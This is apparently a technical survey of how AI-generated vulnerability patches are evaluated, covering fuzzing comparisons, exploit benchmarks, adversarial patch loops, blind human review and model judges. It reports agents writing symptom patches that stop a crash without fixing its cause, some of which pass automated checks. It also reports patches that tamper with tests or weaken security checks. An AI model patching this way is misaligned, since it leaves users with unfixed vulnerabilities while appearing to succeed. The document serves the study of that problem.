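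The method is good at catching patches that remove a feature. One OpenSC function converts a name to a number and uses it as an array index without checking that it is in range. A bad patch had a condition backwards and rejected every valid name. The crash disappeared because the program never reached the array, and the project's tests passed because none checked this behaviour. But given any valid name, the original program creates a file and the patched one doesn't, so any valid name exposes the bad patch. An ordinary encrypted connection would expose the patch that deleted the nDPI feature in the same way.

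The method cannot catch a patch that only adds an exception handler, for much the same reason that existing tests cannot. The handler runs only when the exception occurs, and the rule excludes inputs on which that exception used to crash the program. More inputs would help only if code further up the call stack used to catch the exception on some of them.

Comparing a patched program's output with the original's can even favour the wrong patch. For the temperature file that declares five readings but contains three, the original program computes a wrong average. The guard in `mean` leaves that average unchanged, while the corrected `parse` changes it, so the comparison would flag the correct patch and accept the guard.

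#### How well it works

Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 118 vulnerabilities from 40 projects. They made wrong patches by damaging the developers' fixes, for instance by reversing a condition or changing a limit by one. Of 496 damaged patches, 251 still stopped the crash, so replaying the crash would not have caught them. They used these 251 patches, along with 134 correct ones, in the experiment.

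The results depended heavily on where the harmless inputs came from. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the inputs for the last three rows of this table.

| Source of the inputs | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Model given the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Model aiming at a suspected difference in behaviour | 64% | 18% |
| As above, with inputs shared between patches | 71% | 30% |

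Most of the improvement came from comparing the patches' behaviour with that of the known good fix. When the researchers used the inputs from the third row but checked only for new crashes and failed builds, they caught 6% of the wrong patches instead of 64%.

They attribute only 29% of the false alarms to technical limits of the comparison. Many of the others arose because developers had deliberately changed how the program handled inputs that did not crash it. In one OpenSC fix, for example, the developers corrected a condition, which made the program return an error it had previously ignored. A flagged patch therefore needs review before anyone rejects it, and a developer can check the witness to see whether the change is reasonable.

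The 64% figure does not measure how many agent-written symptom patches the method would catch, because the damaged patches resemble careless mistakes in a good repair and none of them came from a model trying to stop a crash.

### Testing patches with exploits

Many vulnerabilities let an attacker do harm without crashing the program, so a fuzzer may miss them. Researchers can instead test a patch with an exploit.

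In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used published exploits for 23 vulnerabilities in Python projects. They ran each exploit in two isolated copies of the project, identical except for the patch, and counted the patch as successful if the exploit worked on the original and failed on the patched copy. The best of 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired five of the 23.

This result is not comparable with the crash-replay rates of over 90% in 2026. The models in *VulnRepairEval* were older, received only the vulnerable files and had to find the flaw themselves. Some reported that there was no vulnerability, and others wrote patches in a format that could not be applied. The success criterion was also lenient. It included no test of normal behaviour, so a patch that deleted the vulnerable feature would pass as long as the exploit failed.

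*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of 250 tasks, requires a patch both to block the exploits and to pass tests of the project's existing functions. Language models and human reviewers examined patches to find checks that were too lenient or too strict, and the researchers added tests for incomplete repairs that had wrongly passed. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67.1% of attempts. Here too, the agents had to find the vulnerabilities before repairing them, so the failures include flaws they never found as well as bad patches.

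#### Attacking each new patch

*P2Patch* goes further by writing new exploits for each patch. One agent writes an exploit for a reported vulnerability, and a second writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program. If it succeeds, the second agent must block the new exploit too. The agents repeat this for up to four rounds.

A fix in plexus-utils, a library used with the Java build tool Maven, shows how a new attack can reveal a flaw that the original attack misses. A malicious archive could make the library write files outside the folder chosen for unpacking. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path starts with the path of that folder, which blocked the reported attack. But the check compared the paths only as text, so if the folder was `/tmp/x/target`, it also accepted `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. The developers fixed this in 2025.

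The researchers ran the system on their 101 vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The attacking agent got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs, finding 68 new exploits in total. It kept succeeding in later rounds. Among runs that reached each round, it succeeded in 41%, 37%, 53% and 50%, although only eight runs reached the last round. With three other models, it succeeded in 31% to 47% of runs. The researchers did not automatically check whether the new exploits differed in substance, so some may be variations on earlier ones.

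To test whether this improved the final patches, they used separate exploits that neither agent had seen. Patches written in a single pass blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks, and patches from the full process blocked 84.7%. For attacks that the official fix misses, the share blocked rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09.

If the program does not compile or the exploit times out, *P2Patch* also records the run as inconclusive and gives the patch no credit for it. The attack has failed in these cases, but not because of a good repair. Such a failure is easy to mistake for a fix, whether the test runs an exploit or replays a crash.

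When a broad exception handler hides a crash, an attacking agent has the same difficulty as a fuzzer because it has no crash to demonstrate. It could succeed only by finding another route or showing some other harmful effect. A patch can also block every known exploit and still be unacceptable. Two people reviewed the patches that had passed the automatic checks, looking for lost features, weakened security checks and tampering with tests. They rejected one patch by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 by GPT-5.6-luna.

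## Judging patches by reading them

A patch that adds a broad exception handler can pass both a crash replay and fuzzing, but a person who reads the patch may spot the handler immediately. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a comparison of two repair agents, their own Kumushi and OpenAI's Codex, in which people read the agents' patches. The two agents did equally well on automatic checks.

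### Agents that find the right line and then leave it

Wang and colleagues began with the failures of an older agent, PatchAgent. They ran it ten times on each bug and picked out the 24 it never patched. For nine of these, it didn't find or examine the place where the developers made their fix. For another nine, it read the right line but edited something else. For the last six, it edited the right line, but its patches did not compile or did not stop the crash.

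The researchers call the second problem drift and blame it on the long call chains and unrelated files that pile up in the model's context while it explores. These 24 cases don't show how often drift produces a symptom patch, because none of PatchAgent's patches for them passed the checks.

Codex drifted in this way on libsndfile, a library that reads audio files, and its patch did pass. The library unpacks compressed sound in groups of 4 × `channels` bytes. A malformed file can declare a block that does not hold a whole number of groups, and the unpacking loop then writes past its buffer. In its reasoning, Codex stated that the size should be a multiple of the group size. It then read more of the surrounding code and settled on a check inside the loop. Kumushi rejected the file while reading its header. In simplified form:

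```c
/* Codex: skip any write that would miss the buffer */
if (indx < total) samples[indx] = next_sample;

/* Kumushi: reject the file */
if ((blockalign - 4 * channels) % (4 * channels) != 0)
    return SFE_WAV_BAD_BLOCKALIGN;
```

### How Kumushi ranks functions

Kumushi is meant to prevent drift by giving the model a short list of suspect functions before it starts. It collects candidates from many variants of the crash and tags each function with the places it appeared, such as the crash stack, the trace of a variant, or the stack from when the program freed the memory. Each tag has a weight that depends on the type of crash.

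Several tags can describe the same event, so Kumushi groups related tags into families and limits what each family can contribute. A family's score is

`s_f = min(c_f, w₁ + α(w₂ + w₃ + …))`

where w₁ is the largest weight, α shrinks the others and c_f is the family's cap. The function's total score combines the families:

`s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…`

Suppose a program uses memory after freeing it, and one function is on the crash stack (weight 0.85), the free stack (0.90) and the allocation stack (0.65). The last two tags belong to one family, so with α = 0.25 their combined weight is 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65 ≈ 1.06, which the cap reduces to 0.95. Combining this with the crash-stack weight gives a total of 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925. A function that appears only on the crash stack scores 0.85, so a function with two independent links to the crash ranks higher. Lower down the list, Kumushi favours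 source files that are not yet represented.

The ranking fails when the traces don't single out the fault. In one mruby bug, the compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had set the destination of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of an instruction, and the virtual machine read past the end of a table of constants. Kumushi added a bounds check to the virtual machine. Codex wrote a tool to print the compiled instructions, found that they had shifted by one byte and repaired the compiler.

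### Equal results on the automatic checks

Wang and colleagues tested four tools, all using GPT-5.2, on 178 vulnerabilities from 30 C and C++ projects. They call a patch plausible only if it passes the crash replay and the project's tests and stops every variant crash that a fuzzer found in twelve hours. This definition is stricter than the usual one.

| Tool | No patch that passed replay and tests | Failed on a fuzzed variant | Plausible |
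|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.2% | 11.8% | 86.0% |
| Kumushi | 1.7% | 12.9% | 85.4% |
| PatchAgent | 13.5% | 14.6% | 71.9% |
| LoopRepair | 97.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

LoopRepair depends on a program analysis tool that gave usable output for only five of the 178 bugs, so LoopRepair's score mostly reflects the tool's failure. Codex produced plausible patches for 153 bugs and Kumushi for 152, with 144 bugs in common. Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per bug, compared with $0.86 for Codex.

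### The blind review

Eight graduate students with more than a year's experience of vulnerability research then read the 305 plausible patches from Codex and Kumushi. Three of them worked on each bug. They ran the crashing input and identified the root cause before judging the patches, which carried only the labels "tool_a" and "tool_b". Working alone, each rater classified every patch as a root-cause fix or a symptom fix, explained the choice in writing and noted any unrelated edits. The rater then compared the two patches for the same bug. A majority vote settled disagreements between raters.

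| | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Root-cause fixes | 119 of 153 (77.8%) | 129 of 152 (84.9%) |
| Symptom patches | 34 (22.2%) | 23 (15.1%) |
| Patches with unrelated edits | 33 (21.6%) | 43 (28.3%) |
| Preferred, out of 144 pairs | 39 | 68 |

The other 37 pairs were ties. All 57 symptom patches had passed the fuzzing. The fuzzer or the raters rejected 55 of the 174 Codex patches that passed the crash replay and the project's tests, a false discovery rate of 32%. They rejected 46 of 175 such patches from Kumushi, or 26%.

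The difference in root-cause fixes could be due to chance, since a standard test on the totals gives a p-value of about 0.11, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The preferences are much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065), but they measure something broader. If both patches fixed the cause, raters preferred the one aimed more precisely at the fault, and then the one with fewer unrelated edits. If neither did, they preferred the one that covered more routes to the crash. Only 57 patches were symptom patches, so at most 57 pairs compared a root-cause fix with a symptom patch, and at least 50 of the 107 clear preferences were between two patches of the same kind. The study shows that raters preferred Kumushi's patches, but only suggests that Kumushi repairs more causes.

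Wang and colleagues built one of the two tools, so the blinding is important. It may have been imperfect, because if "tool_a" was the same agent throughout, raters could have learned to recognise its habits.

The comparison also can't show that the ranking made the difference. Kumushi's prompt told the model to correct the place where bad data arises, to guard the crash site only as a last resort, and never to enlarge a buffer. Codex didn't get these instructions. A developer could easily add them to any agent, and they might account for much of the gap.

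### The symptom patches that reviewers found

Wang and colleagues sorted the 57 symptom patches by how they avoided the crash.

| Kind | What the patch does | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-site guard | Adds a check directly around the operation that crashed | 13 | 7 |
| Downstream guard | Protects one caller of a faulty function but not the others | 4 | 5 |
| Value masking | Replaces a bad value with an acceptable one | 4 | 4 |
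| Corrupt-state tolerance | Detects damaged data but does not prevent the damage | 4 | 4 |
| Trigger block | Blocks only inputs shaped like the crashing one | 3 | 0 |
| Incomplete coverage | Closes one route to the fault and leaves another | 2 | 1 |
| Lifetime masking | Keeps memory alive instead of correcting when the program frees it | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong location | Changes code that did not contribute to the crash | 1 | 1 |
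| Ineffective guard | Adds a check that cannot fire or tests the wrong condition | 1 | 0 |

In the temperature program, returning 0 from `mean` when the count exceeds 8 is a crash-site guard. Setting the count to 8 is value masking, and a guard for a count of exactly 20 is a trigger block.

Reviewers can't rely on the form of a patch, because the most common root-cause fix was also a bounds check (42 by Codex and 43 by Kumushi). In the XML library libxml2, both agents changed the same line, which moves the parser's cursor back one character and can put it before the start of the text. Codex added a check for whether the parser had already stopped, while Kumushi limited the step so that the cursor could never pass the start. Codex's patch counted as a symptom fix because the parser might reach that line before its status changes to "stopped". But neither agent changed the earlier function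 that leaves the parser with an empty text, so another reviewer might have called both patches symptom fixes.

Wang and colleagues suggest that software could flag patches confined to functions on the crash stack. Such a filter would raise many false alarms, because most fixes by developers also change a function on the stack. Flagging only patches inside the crashing function might work better. In *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that only 3.1% of 4,986 accepted fixes for Linux kernel crashes were in that function, although 77.5% were in the same file.

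### How far reviewers agree, and what their time costs

Two raters gave the same verdict on a Codex patch 81% of the time and on a Kumushi patch 86% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two people who call nearly everything a root-cause fix will often agree. A statistic called kappa corrects for this; it is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 for Codex, 0.62 for Kumushi and 0.54 for the choice between the two patches. These values indicate moderate agreement, so a single reviewer's verdict on a single patch is not very reliable.

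Wang and colleagues estimate that reviewing a patch takes 16 minutes. The number comes from a 2014 experiment by Tao and colleagues on debugging with automatically generated patches, so it is only a rough guide. At that rate, reading each of the 305 patches three times would take 244 hours.

### Whether the developers' fix is a fair standard

The raters could look at the developers' fix but did not have to treat it as correct, since developers write bad patches too. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes CVE-2018-7191, a vulnerability whose first fix added a check on a device's name. The developer introduced a new bug by assuming that the checking function returns only 0 for success, when any value of 0 or more means success.

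Code review catches some of these mistakes. Bai, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the history of 6,946 fixed kernel bugs and found several versions of the patch for 1,099 of them. Correctness problems were a reason for revision in 25.4% of those cases, and incomplete fixes were a reason in 16.5%. A fix that has passed review is better evidence than a developer's first attempt.

Even merged fixes don't satisfy every maintainer. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The sample included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. On average they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to an acceptable change, so many of their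 objections must have been minor. Treating one maintainer's verdict as the truth would still mean counting about a third of the projects' own fixes as wrong.

The developers' tests partly avoid this problem. Le and colleagues prefer them because they record the maintainers' idea of correct behaviour instead of the researchers'. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the tests are sometimes strict because developers write them to check one particular change.

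A developer's fix is therefore good evidence of what the program should do, but a correct patch need not look like it. The reviewer has to identify the requirements the fix meets and ignore its incidental details.

### Model judges with written requirements

Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to automate review on this basis in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. They first tested how well people agree. Three of them each wrote their own requirements and used them to judge 52 patches for five bugs that sanitizers had found. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.31. When a rater judged the same patches again with a colleague's requirements, the two sets of verdicts did not match well either (0.35 to 0.49). Three new raters who shared one agreed set of requirements for each bug reached 0.66.

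The researchers then had a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, draft the requirements from the bug report and the developers' fix. Each draft stated the root cause, listed what a valid patch must do, and gave examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Developers corrected 44 of the 50 drafts. In 31 they removed unnecessary requirements, in ten they removed details that only the developers' own fix would match, and in nine they corrected factual errors.

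The model judged each patch from the bug report, the patch itself and the corrected requirements. It wrote out its reasoning, then gave a verdict of valid or invalid with a short justification. The team compared the model's verdicts with those of three people, who accepted 44 and rejected 71 of 115 patches that had passed the crash test. The counts in this table were calculated from the published rates.

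| What the model received | Valid patches it accepted (of 44) | Invalid patches it accepted (of 71) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected requirements | 41 | 22 | 0.57 |
| Uncorrected requirements | 29 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Only the developers' fix | 37 | 29 | 0.39 |

With corrected requirements, 49 of the model's 52 rejections were right, but 22 of its 63 acceptances were wrong. Such a judge can safely discard many bad patches, but a person still has to read the ones it accepts. Fourteen of the 22 wrongly accepted patches had also divided the human raters. On the 81 patches where the raters had all agreed from the start, kappa rose to 0.75. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy because the raters used the same written requirements, so a mistake in the requirements would have misled both the model and the raters without being counted as an error.

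Of the model's 25 errors, ten were cases where it missed a stated requirement, and nine were cases where it differed from the raters about unnecessary changes. When the team ran it on all 504 patches that had passed the crash test, it also rejected five for compilation errors that did not exist.

The model rejected 219 of the 504 patches (43%), but only about 27% of those rejections, or about 12% of all the patches, were for not addressing the root cause. About 61% of the rejections were for breaking a listed requirement, which could be a matter of coding style. The true share of symptom patches is probably higher than 12%, because the model also accepted nearly a third of the invalid patches in the smaller sample.

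Huang and colleagues' kernel judge agreed with people more often, but it only had to decide whether a patch matched the developers' fix.

A model can also correctly reject bad code but misidentify the bug. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models judged small programs. When they correctly rejected a faulty one, their explanations described the visible failure at least 91% of the time but named the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. Such a model may have trouble telling a patch that fixes the cause from one that fixes only the symptom.

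### Reviewers that can run the code

Newer models can do more than read patches. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude models review 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*). Each patch had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, but 55 were wrong and 35 were correct according to the stricter SWE-ABS tests and a later check of every label.

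The reviewer received the problem report and the patched code, and could run commands and write its own tests. It could not see the official fix or use the internet. The researchers instructed it to reject a patch only if the patch failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that matters. They varied the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium | High |
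|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 33 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 35 | 28 |

Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each setting. A high-effort review cost about 12 cents, which is cheap enough to run on every patch, but high-effort reviews accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they had described the defect that made the patch wrong. Accepting the patch anyway may sometimes have been reasonable, because another model judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report did not require what the failing test checks. The report clearly required it for only six, and at medium or high effort Opus accepted one of those. Six patches are too few to show how good the reviewer is when the requirement is clear.

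Of the 27 false alarms, in which a correct patch was rejected, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has. This is another reason to doubt the official fix as a standard.

Remembering the official fix did not seem to help Opus reject wrong patches. For some problems, it could reproduce all the new lines of the fix from the report alone, which suggests that it had seen them in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for these problems, compared with 31% for problems where it remembered only part of the fix. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but these problems could also have been harder to review.

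Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses such reviews to approve code. The patches were for reported Django problems, not crashes found by fuzzing, so a reviewer that can replay a crash and trace it with a debugger might do better or worse.

### What maintainers say when they reject a patch

Maintainers seldom explain why they reject a model's patch. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists "incorrect fix", meaning that the change leaves the underlying problem in place, among the reasons they give, but they closed most of the pull requests without comment. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found the same for security patches, many of which lapsed through inactivity.

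*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 5.6% of the cases analysed to an incorrect fix and 2.6% to an unsuitable approach. Maintainers more often rejected a fix because it was no longer relevant, for instance because another change had replaced it. These percentages don't measure how often patches treat only the symptom, since a maintainer may close a pull request before anyone has examined its logic.

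It is unclear whether maintainers reject LLM-written fixes more often than those written by people. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) reports that they rejected 54% of 83 fixes openly labelled as AI-generated and 50% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

METR paid maintainers to review every patch and give a reason for their decision, so no patch went unanswered. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by models released up to late 2025. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human patches, METR estimates that they would not merge about half of the model patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code, and others were only badly written. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor could have revised the patch after the first review.

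Some maintainers now restrict LLM-written patches before reading them. In August 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman announced that staging, the part of the Linux kernel for drivers that do not yet meet its standards, would no longer take patches written with a language model. The exception is a security fix whose author can prove, by testing on the actual hardware, that it fixes something. This test filters out patches for imaginary bugs, but a patch that only stops the crash could still pass. Other kernel maintainers get help from models. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) reports that review agents such as Sashiko now inspect submitted patches at scale and comment on the mailing lists, where human reviewers are the main bottleneck.
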